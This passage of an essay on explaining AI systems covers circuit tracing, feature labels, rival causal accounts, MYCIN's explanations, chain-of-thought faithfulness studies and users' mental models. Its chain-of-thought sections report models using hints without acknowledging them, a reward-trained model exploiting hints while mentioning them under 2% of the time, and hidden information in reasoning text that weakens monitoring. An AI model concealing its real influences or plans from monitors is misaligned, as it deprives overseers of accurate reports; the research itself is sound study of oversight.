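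The swap also differs from a strict interchange intervention. To suppress a feature, the team set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, although features never become negative on their own. They also chose how strongly to activate the replacement, and some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation. The tests therefore put the model into states it might never reach by itself, like the loan network with h1 set to −1. The result is still impressive, because a model in a meaningless state would be unlikely to name the right capital.

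Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their impression, not a measured success rate, and they published only examples that worked. Even in those, they say they found only a small part of what was going on. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

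Part of the difficulty is that the second network is an imperfect copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which describes the method in detail, reports that the largest copy of a smaller model predicted the same next piece of text as the original for only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and matching outputs don't guarantee that the two networks work in the same way. The method also doesn't explain an important process called attention, which language models use to move information from one word to another. The diagrams show what information moved, but not why.

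### Putting features into words

A feature is only a unit in a network, so someone has to decide to call it "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues do this mostly by hand, looking at passages in which the feature is active, the words it makes more or less likely, and the features it is connected to. The easiest features to label are those that respond to a specific word or promote one. Features in the middle layers are usually more abstract and take more work. The team sometimes started from computer-generated labels, but found that people's labels were generally more reliable.

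We can score a feature's label by asking a person or another language model to predict, from the label alone, which passages will activate the feature, then measuring how well the predictions match the real activations. This is a sensible check of what activates the feature, but it doesn't test how the feature affects the output. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that becomes active just before the model is likely to write "Austin" and makes that word less likely. The label "about to write Austin" would score well, but a reader would probably conclude that the feature promotes the word. To catch this mistake, we have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

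Labels also leave things out. One of the features in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas. "Texas" is a fair summary for the question about Dallas, where the legal part doesn't matter, but an engineer who relied on the same label for a question about Texan courts would miss something important. In another example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model identifies basketball as Michael Jordan's sport. The group of features for Jordan and other celebrities includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers kept it in the group because it seemed to play the same role as the others in the sentence they studied.

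People can also read too much into the labels given to features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features work out the last digit while others estimate the rough size of the answer (although, if someone asks how it did the sum, its answer describes carrying the one, as children learn to do). When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it changed to 91. The first result could be explained by the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second doesn't fit that explanation, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. They mention this as a warning, because most readers would have believed the explanation if only the first result had been published.

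Lindsey and colleagues guarded against some of this by choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. They still describe the short labels as very rough, and they provide an interactive version of each diagram where readers can look up the details. Readers who see only the boxes marked "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" get a much tidier picture than the researchers had.

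### Different accounts that pass the same tests

In 2025, Méloux et al. and Sutter et al. raised the more basic objection that several incompatible accounts of a network can pass the same tests. The network that adds three numbers shows how this can happen.

In trained networks, a quantity is often spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things, rather than held by a particular group of neurons as we have assumed so far. Researchers therefore look for the quantity along a direction in the space of all the neurons' values. A method called distributed alignment search rotates the axes of this space until one behaves like the variable they want to find. Geiger and colleagues used it on a network that had learned to compare two pairs of shapes. They could tell nothing about the network's procedure from its weights, but after a suitable rotation, they found that a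 simple step-by-step procedure was an abstraction of the network.

Now suppose one layer of the adding network has three neurons that hold copies of the three numbers, and a later layer adds all three in one step. We rotate the copying layer's axes so that one measures the sum of the first two numbers and another measures their difference. In the run on (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. We replace only the sum, using the value 9 from the run on (4, 5, 6). The two numbers with a sum of 9 and a difference of −1 are 4 and 5, so the network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The same replacement works for every pair of inputs, so the layer passes the whole series of tests for having added the first two numbers, even though it hasn't added anything.

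With a different rotation, the network also passes the tests for having added the last two numbers first. The two accounts of what it adds first contradict each other, and both are wrong, because we did the addition ourselves when we chose the axes. A more flexible translation than a rotation would make it even easier for us to do the network's computation ourselves.

One reply is to test more hypotheses and note which ones fail. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trains GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and sets out five hypotheses about each layer. The layer may hold the three numbers separately, it may have added any two of them, or it may have added all three. If we apply these hypotheses to three imaginary layers and allow any rotation, we get the following results.

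| What the layer really holds | Hypotheses that pass every test |
|---|---|
| All three numbers separately | All five |
| The sum of the first two, and the third | "First two added" and "all three added" |
| The total | "All three added" |

Each layer passes a different set of tests, so we can tell the layers apart even though they all pass the last test. If a layer has already added the first two numbers, we can't replace the first number alone, because the layer no longer holds it. To show that a layer has added the first two numbers, we also have to show that it fails the test for holding them separately, so a 100% score on the test of one hypothesis is not enough.

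We can also check whether the altered states occur naturally. If we insert the sum of the first two numbers from (4, 6, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the copying layer ends up holding 4.5 and 5.5, which no whole-number input could produce. A layer that stores the sum itself would contain 10, as it does whenever the first two numbers add up to 10.

These replies work well for addition because we can list the alternatives. They are much less reassuring for a language model, where the right account may be one that nobody has thought of. But anyone who suspects a rival account can test it on the same network with perfect control over every value, which researchers can't do when they disagree about the causes of an economic crisis.

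Another suggestion, from Schuster and Boge, is to trust an explanation more if different methods produce it in comparable contexts. But they warn that all the methods may be wrong together, so each one must first give consistent results in closely related cases. Consistency would not be enough in our example, because the rotation test gives the same misleading result for every pair of inputs, and another method that allowed the same rotations would probably agree with it.

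### Whether there is one right description

When researchers divide a neural network into features, the number of features and how specific they are depend on choices the researchers make. If they allow more units, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and they have no principled way to decide which version is right. These results cast doubt on the assumption, which researchers often make, that there is a single correct set of features.

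Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this may not be a problem. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, one description of a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge each description by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network for a given purpose.

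This is convincing when two descriptions differ only in detail. One diagram may have a single feature for Texas where another has separate features for its cities, its laws and its name, and both can be correct. But it doesn't help with the adding network, where the two accounts differ on whether a layer has added the first two numbers or the last two. They predict different results when we replace a single number, so they can't both be correct.

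Williams and colleagues also ask what makes a feature represent one thing rather than another. They complain that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a pattern of activity, and for what it represents, such as the state of Texas. We can measure and change the pattern, but to say what it represents, we have to decide whether that depends on the inputs that activate it, its effects on the output, or both. The answer can matter in practice, as it does for the feature that becomes active before "Austin" and makes that word less likely.

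They also defend studying ordinary behaviour, which researchers who look inside networks tend to regard as inferior. Unexpected mistakes show what needs explaining, and patterns of mistakes can show which procedure a network is using. The Dallas example suggests a simple test. If the model works through the state, it should also give "Austin" for Houston, San Antonio and small Texan towns rarely mentioned with the capital in its training data. If it relies on memorised links, it should do worse on the small towns. A user could try this without seeing the model's features. However, a model can have both routes, as this one does, and the user would not know which one produced a particular answer.

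## Written reasoning and self-reports as causal accounts

Most language model users never see the model's features or change anything inside it. To learn why it gave an answer, they read what it wrote before the answer or ask it afterwards. MYCIN also gave its explanations in sentences, and researchers who studied them found that they addressed only one of the questions people meant by "why".

### What MYCIN's trace left out

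In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected people to accept a program's advice more readily if the program could explain its actions. The program MYCIN let doctors ask for an explanation during a consultation. Clancey gives an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that this will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and prints the rule that connects the two. After a second WHY, it replies that it needs this to determine whether he has received steroids. After a third, it shows a rule about bacterial meningitis that counts steroids as evidence that the cause is E. coli or one of two related bacteria.

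MYCIN answered every WHY by looking up the rule that needed the missing fact and what that rule was meant to conclude. The replies were faithful because the program was using these rules.

Clancey wanted to use the same rules to teach medical students, but found that the replies helped them little. For example, one rule forbids giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no information about bones or teeth, so a student who asked why could only get the rule back.

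MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It tried rules in the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. Some conditions in the rules were misleading. One rule applied to alcoholics over 17. The age condition was there only to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but in the printed rule it looked like medical evidence.

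The blackened teeth explain why a doctor wrote the rule and why the rule is sensible, but they are not a missing cause of MYCIN's output. If tetracycline turned out to be harmless to teeth, the program would still withhold it from children. We saw the same difference with the loan, where the reason the program refused the applicant was not necessarily a reason to think she would default. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule but do not prove it correct.

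When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Some justifications were false but still help people remember the rules. For example, students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose, an explanation biologists have discredited.

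### Explaining without the trace

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, concluded that traces of a program's reasoning suit the engineers who maintain the program much better than the people who use it. A good explanation for users often has to reorganise that reasoning and add knowledge the program never used. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem that a program has to solve after it has found its answer.

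Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further and did not use the trace at all. Their program explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. If a user asks why a cutting tool has a square insert of size 15, the program searches a knowledge base for a rule that fits the case and supports the choice, although the planning program may have chosen the insert in some other way. The explanation it returns is that inserts of this kind are recommended for cuts with a medium chip section, and the user can also request the name of the textbook the rule came from.

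Kühn and Birk asked whether this deceives the user. They compared three plans, which ideally would be identical: the one that works best in practice, the one the planning program proposed, and the one best supported by the explaining program's arguments. In their view, the user needs to know how close the proposed plan is to the best one, and it matters much less whether the planning program used the same arguments. If the stored knowledge favours a different insert from the one in the plan, the explaining program reports that it can't justify the plan's choice. They accept that developers still need a trace.

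This is convincing for lathes, because a machinist mainly wants to know whether the plan is any good. It would be a dangerous way to write refusal letters. A bank could use a second program to find respectable arguments for every refusal, including those that were really due to the applicant's sex. Even if the arguments were sound, they would not tell her what had happened to her application. (The letter that blamed an unstable employment history was a reconstruction of this kind, and not even a sound one.)

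### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer because the model writes it before the answer. It can also influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. But nothing guarantees that the text includes everything that affects the answer.

To test for omissions, researchers add something to a question that they expect to influence the answer, then check whether the model's text mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that predate today's reasoning models. Suggested answers and similar cues influenced the models' answers without appearing in their explanations, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1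 39% of the time. Texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer text isn't necessarily more complete.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young used a but-for test, counting a hint as an influence if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers in total.

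Young then used two methods to decide whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. In the main one, a language model judged whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, Young searched the text for telltale words such as "professor", and used three other language models only if the search found none.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
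|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give the most different results for the professor hint. Presumably the model mentions the professor in nearly all the texts, but in many of them it then argues for the suggested answer as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. A reader would then know about the hint but not that it had changed the answer.

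The rate also varied greatly between models. Under the main judge, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen's team had found. Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging was more lenient. If such details can nearly double the result, it makes little sense to quote a single figure for how faithful a model's reasoning text is.

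People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks models systematically suppress the information, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to that instruction naturally leaves out a lot.

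The kind of hint can matter even more than the model. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. More encouragingly, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other language models do, even after allowing for false positives.

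All these rates leave out cases in which a hint influences the model without changing its answer. If a model would have chosen C anyway and the hint also points to C, the experiment records no influence, even though the model may have relied on the hint instead of working out the answer. The but-for test failed in the same way for the applicant with two faults.

### Taking steps out of the text

Written reasoning can also contain steps that had no effect on the answer. Researchers test which steps had an effect by changing the text and letting the model continue from there. In early experiments that Young mentions, Lanham and colleagues cut off the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied a lot from task to task.

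Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied individual sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one reasoning text that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The 20 texts averaged 144 sentences.

In one of these problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by assuming that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count.

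To measure how much a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept only the runs in which the model had written something with a different meaning in its place. They then compared the final answers:

importance of a sentence = D(answers without it, answers with it)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. Suppose that without a certain sentence the model answers "20" in 80% of runs and "19" in the rest, and that with the sentence it answers "20" in 30% and "19" in 70%. Then D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), which is about 0.53.

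By this measure, the sentences that mattered most were those where the model made a plan or expressed doubt about what it had written. Calculations mattered less. But when the team interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations changed the answers most.

Both results make sense, because which step "caused" the answer depends on whether we let the model replace what we removed. Once the model has written that it will convert the number to decimal, it will probably do the conversion, however the next sentence is worded. If we delete the calculation, the model writes it again, so the deletion makes little difference to the final answer. If we force an answer before the calculation, the model has to answer without it.

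The experiments show that reasoning text affects the model's answers, at least on problems that are hard for the model, but not that each sentence does what its words describe. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from using a given sentence while leaving it in place, and measured how this changed the probabilities of later words. The results agreed only loosely with those from rewriting sentences (the average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together). They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and the rewriting is noisy, but it still leaves a lot of room for the two methods to disagree about any particular sentence.

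### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

Readers may not recognise the important steps even if the text includes all of them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 native English speakers who had at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving 15 primary-school maths problems.

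Each question shows a reasoning text up to a certain sentence, the target, and marks four earlier sentences. The participant has to pick the only one of the four whose removal would make the model write a substantially different target. The participant also sees the beginning of what the model would have written instead.

To find the correct sentences, Levy and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time, left the others as they were, and had the model write the target again. Another language model rated how similar the old and new versions were, and the team used only clear cases. They always had the model choose the most probable next word, so chance could not explain any change.

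Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question and could earn bonuses for good scores. Those who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or experience of reading such texts. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

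How damaging this result is depends on what the test counts as a cause. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the marked sentences restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and most of us would choose it as the cause. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without this sentence, the model starts the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the sentence about the 60 metres makes no difference, because the model can still read the figure in the problem.

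The applicant's low income also failed the but-for test because something else was enough to produce the result. Failing the test doesn't show that her income was irrelevant, or that the model wrote "60 meters" without using the information that a sprint is 60 metres. The participants who chose that sentence were wrong about what would happen if it were removed, but they may have been right that the figure came from it.

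In another problem, about the price of 16 glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on the discount calculation, but according to the test, it depended on the opening words of the text, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have started to state the total instead of questioning it. The filler therefore affected whether the model checked its work at that point, even though it gave no reason to doubt the total.

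Always choosing the most probable word may also exaggerate small effects. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of writing one sentence next and a 49% chance of writing another. Deleting almost any earlier sentence could make the second option more likely, and the test would then record a complete change. If the model instead picked each word at random according to its probability, as chatbots usually do, it would write the two sentences about equally often whether or not the earlier sentence was deleted. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing many runs.

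The test also does not measure whether a deletion changes the final answer. The models solved all 15 problems correctly, and some of the changes were clearly harmless. In a problem about a dance class, the model divides 16 by 4 to find a quarter of the students, and after the deletion it starts multiplying 16 by 0.25 instead.

Levy and colleagues call these models a new kind of language user, whose sentences depend on each other in ways that are foreign to us. We would need a comparison with people to know this, but nobody can rerun a person's train of thought with one sentence deleted. If we could, we might find that phrases like "hmm, let's see" affect human reasoning too.

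Their narrower conclusion is more convincing. A doctor reading MYCIN's trace could see which conclusion depended on which fact, because the trace included the rule linking them. A reasoning text has no such links, and readers who infer them as they would in ordinary prose will often be wrong about how removing a sentence would affect the output.

### Explaining a sum afterwards

When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the reply is by definition a reconstruction. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, although it had used a different method.

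This isn't very surprising. The model learned to explain sums from text in which people describe carrying the one. It learned to do sums by getting better at predicting the answers, and no text specified which internal steps to use.

Kühn and Birk could defend this explanation well, because the school method correctly gives 95 and anyone can check it on paper, so it shows a user that the answer is right. Its only fault is that it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. An engineer who believed it would expect the model to make the mistakes children make, such as forgetting to carry the one and answering 85. When researchers interfered with the model's features, they got wrong answers of a different kind.

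People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. The shoppers strongly preferred those furthest to the right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations name a reason that would be plausible for anybody, rather than looking inside themselves for the cause.

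The comparison makes the model's answer seem less strange, but it doesn't make the answer more useful. We have also known other people all our lives and have some idea of when to distrust their reasons, but we have much less experience with language models.

### Whether a model has any access to itself

A reconstructed explanation could still draw on the process that produced the answer. While a language model writes the explanation, it can use internal values that it computed when it read the question and wrote the answer, as well as the words themselves. Experiments can test whether models' explanations do draw on that process.

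Nisbett and Wilson's argument can be tested, because if people only guess at their own reasons, an outsider should be able to guess just as well. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Binder and colleagues (2024), in which a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than a different model could. This suggests that the model had some information about itself that the other model lacked.

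A model can predict its output without knowing what caused it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could predict its answer to 36 + 59 by doing the sum, but it would still describe the wrong method. To learn about causes, we have to ask what would have changed the output. Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to this by asking a model how it would have answered the same question without a hint. A model that can reliably tell what it would have answered without the hint knows whether the hint was a but-for cause of its answer.

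Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how they weigh different considerations, for instance when choosing between imaginary flats. The study shows that a model's reports about its own decisions can become accurate with training. However, researchers need to know the true weights to compare them with the reports. The method would therefore be harder to apply to a question such as why a chatbot gave a customer bad advice, because nobody knows the true weights to train on.

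Hase and Potts developed a method that doesn't need such a list. They had a model answer questions with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model read the reasoning the first model gave with the cue and tried to predict its answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state more clearly whether the cue had influenced its answer. The researchers then trained the first model on the reasoning that led to correct predictions. This training discouraged the model from leaving out a cue's influence, but not from relying on the cue.

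This raised the second model's score by 35 points on a 0-to-100 scale that penalises both missed influences and false alarms. Accuracy improved by only 2 points on questions altered in more general ways, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training on cues in favour of an answer produced no comparable gain for cues against one. So the model may have learned to mention a particular kind of influence without getting better at reporting influences in general.

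This is also an odd way to get a trace, because the model learns from texts that it rewrote after the researchers knew what had influenced the answer. It is therefore learning to produce good reconstructions in advance. If the reconstructions are accurate, users have little reason to complain, but an engineer would still want to know whether the sentence about the professor comes from the process that changed the answer or from a learned tendency to write such sentences whenever a professor is mentioned.

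### How much to rely on the text

According to Levy and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues on theoretical grounds against using reasoning text as a faithful explanation. Hase and Potts cite the paper on how widely people still use reasoning text that way. If an explanation has to name the causes of an output, the evidence from the hints supports the paper's argument, since a text that leaves out the professor doesn't explain an answer that changed because of the professor.

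Others defend reasoning text for a more modest purpose, monitoring. Many developers now have a person or a second model read the text for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues (2025) that the text can be very informative for this even if it doesn't match the internal computation exactly, as long as it is connected with the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

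We can estimate how informative it is. Suppose a hint changes 30% of a model's answers, which is within the range Young found. Suppose also that the text wrongly gives the hint as a reason in 5% of the cases where the hint made no difference. The 5% is invented, but the estimate needs some false alarm rate.

| When a hint changed the answer, the text acknowledges it in | Chance that the hint changed the answer if the text acknowledges it | Chance that it did if the text doesn't |
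|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases (Young's average) | 86% | 12% |
| 25% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025) | 68% | 25% |

In both rows, an acknowledgement is strong evidence that the hint mattered. But with the older model, a missing acknowledgement lowers the chance that the hint mattered only from 30% to 25%, so we learn almost nothing from it. Monitors should take a plan to cheat seriously if they find one in the text, but they shouldn't assume that the model has no such plan because the text doesn't mention one, especially if the model had some reason to leave it out.

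Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can use a hint to choose C without mentioning the hint, but it can't easily solve a long maths problem without writing out steps, and Bogdan's experiments show that the intermediate text changes the result. Even then, the words may not mean what they seem to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can hide information in reasoning text in a form that people can't read.

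Training can also weaken the connection. Chen and colleagues gave a model hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing those answers. It learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases. This is a problem for monitoring, because developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding their final answers, and a mistake in the reward could teach a model a shortcut that doesn't appear in its reasoning text. Hase and Potts' results suggest that further training could restore some of the missing information if developers already know what kind of influence to look for.

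## How an explanation changes a user's mental model

Someone who reads an explanation, such as a refusal letter, a diagram of features or a reasoning text, already has some idea of how the system works. The explanation may correct that idea, add to it or leave it unchanged. To predict which, we need to know what a mental model is.

### Models in the head

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people think by running a small-scale model of the world. Someone with such a model can try out several actions in her head, pick the best one and prepare for future events. The model doesn't have to look like what it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that doesn't look like the sea but works like the tide in the ways that matter.

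Philip Johnson-Laird turned this into a theory of understanding in *Mental Models* (1983). He argued that understanding inflation or a computer means having a working model of it in your mind. The model can be far simpler than the real thing, just as a clock is a simple model of the earth's rotation. "No loan below 40,000, and none with a default" would be a working model of the lender's program. An applicant who had it could predict every decision without knowing anything about the computer.

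Ehrlich recalls in *The essential role of mental models in HCI* that in the early 1980s, researchers who studied how people use computers took up the idea that users form mental models and act on them. The models they found were often poor. Donald Norman watched people use pocket calculators and reported in 1983 that their models were incomplete and unstable, because people forgot details and mixed up similar machines. Some pressed the clear key several times when once was enough. Norman called such habits superstitious but saw some sense in them, because pressing a key again takes less effort than remembering which calculator needs it. A bank therefore can't assume that someone who understood its letter will still remember both conditions a year later.

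### Learning a control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing how a device works helps people who only want to operate it. Everyone learned to use the same panel of switches, buttons and lights. One group learned the procedures by rote. The other group first learned what was supposedly behind the panel, a weapon from *Star Trek* that drew power from the ship through a booster and then one of two accumulators.

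The group that knew this learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately and carried them out more quickly. When a procedure contained unnecessary steps, they were also much more likely to find the shortcut.

In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded from later work that such knowledge helps because people can use it to infer the exact steps. Someone who knows that either accumulator can feed the weapon can work out what to do when one fails, even if nobody has taught her that case. Knowing the device's overall function or the principles behind it was not important. Kieras also wrote a program that made the same inferences, and used it to predict how long people would pause before each step, based on how much they had to work out. The pauses he had recorded supported the predictions.

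This suggests that much of what companies write about their AI systems is of little use for prediction. "Our system helps us lend responsibly" describes a function, and "it learns from past applications" describes a principle. The applicant needs to know how her income and her default are connected to the decision. But the panel had only a few parts, so the experimenters could describe all the connections between them in a short text, which nobody could do for a large neural network.

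### What the listener already knows

Kieras and Bovair could assume that nobody had seen their panel before. Usually the listener already knows something, and Halpern and Pearl include this in their definition. They define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the listener is unsure of and that would, if true, be an actual cause of what she wants explained.

Suppose a clerk knows the lender's rule and hears that the program has refused someone, but he hasn't seen her form. He thinks three situations are possible. She may have a low income, a default, or both. Call this set of situations K. A fact X = x explains the refusal to him if it meets four conditions:

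- EX1: The refusal happens in every situation in K. The clerk is sure that it happened and only wants to know why.
- EX2: In every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the refusal. (This means that it meets the conditions for an actual cause, except that it may include irrelevant facts.)
- EX3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets EX2.
- EX4: X = x is false in at least one situation in K and true in at least one other. The clerk can't already know it, and he can't have ruled it out.

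The applicant's low income meets all four, and so does her default. A colleague who mentions only the income has therefore explained the refusal to the clerk. The explanation is less misleading to the clerk than it was to the applicant, because the clerk knows the rule and realises that the applicant may also have a default.

If the clerk worked with the lenient program, which refuses only people with both faults, he wouldn't need an explanation, because he could infer from the refusal alone that she had both. K would contain a single situation, so no fact could meet EX4.

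The definition requires only that the listener think an explanation possible, not that it be true. Halpern and Pearl say we can easily add truth as a condition, and for a refusal letter we clearly should.

They also allow partial explanations. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and somebody says that she went to the Canary Islands. The trip doesn't fully explain the tan, since it may have been cloudy there and she may have got the tan at a salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 90%, given her trip and her tan, the trip is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. A second measure, explanatory power, depends on how likely the fact was to cause the outcome, judged before anyone knew the outcome. A falling barometer has no explanatory power for rain, because it doesn't cause rain.

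Halpern and Pearl point out that people can create explanations by inventing names, such as by attributing a mystery to the gods or giving a group of symptoms a medical label. "Your risk score was too high" works in much the same way. An applicant who suspected that an employee had lost her form would learn something new from it, but she still wouldn't know what had raised the score.

Our applicant is in the opposite position to the clerk, because she knows her income and her default but not the rule. Halpern and Pearl take an example of this from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear that he spent years in an asbestos factory, while someone who already knows about the factory needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

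To cover such cases, they let the listener be uncertain about the causal model as well. Each member of K is then a causal model paired with a situation, and an explanation consists of a statement about the model and a fact. Suppose the applicant thinks the program may refuse people for a low income alone, for a default alone, for either one, or only for both together. We can compare letters by how many of these rules they leave open.

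| Sentence in the letter | Rules that she still thinks possible |
|---|---|
| "You have a low income and a default." | All four |
| "Your low income counted against you." | Income only, either, both |
| "Your low income is enough for a refusal." | Income only, either |
| "Either fault is enough for a refusal." | Either |

The top sentence tells her nothing new. Only the bottom one tells her what she would have to change.

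Strictly, though, the formal definition doesn't count even the bottom sentence as an explanation, because EX4 still requires the listener to be unsure of the fact, and the applicant is sure of both her faults. The definition also excludes the person who knew about Johansson's job, although Halpern and Pearl clearly want to include him. An obvious fix is to require only that the listener be unsure of the fact or of the statement about the model.

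### Correcting the user's model

Many people are sure of something false. If the applicant is certain that banks look only at income, K doesn't contain the true rule, so no sentence can pick it out. She has to give up that belief before she can accept the true rule.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines explanation as correcting the user's mental model. The paper is about planners, programs that work out a series of actions to reach a goal. A planner's model contains the starting situation, the goal, and a list of actions with their costs, requirements and effects. The user has her own model of the same task. She will find a plan puzzling if her model contains a lower-cost plan or implies that the planner's plan can't work.

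The planner therefore looks for a set of corrections to the user's model, all of them true according to its own model, such that

cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

An explanation that achieves this is called complete, and the smallest complete explanation is called minimally complete. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines explanation in essentially the same way.

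Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may fall over. To carry a block to another place, it plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know that the robot has to be tucked and lowered to move, or that tucking also lowers the body, which makes a separate crouch unnecessary. If every action counts equally, her view of the plan depends on which of these facts she has learned.

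| What the user has learned | Cheapest plan in her model | How the robot's plan looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered body | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Impossible |
| Moving requires a lowered body, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Tied for best |
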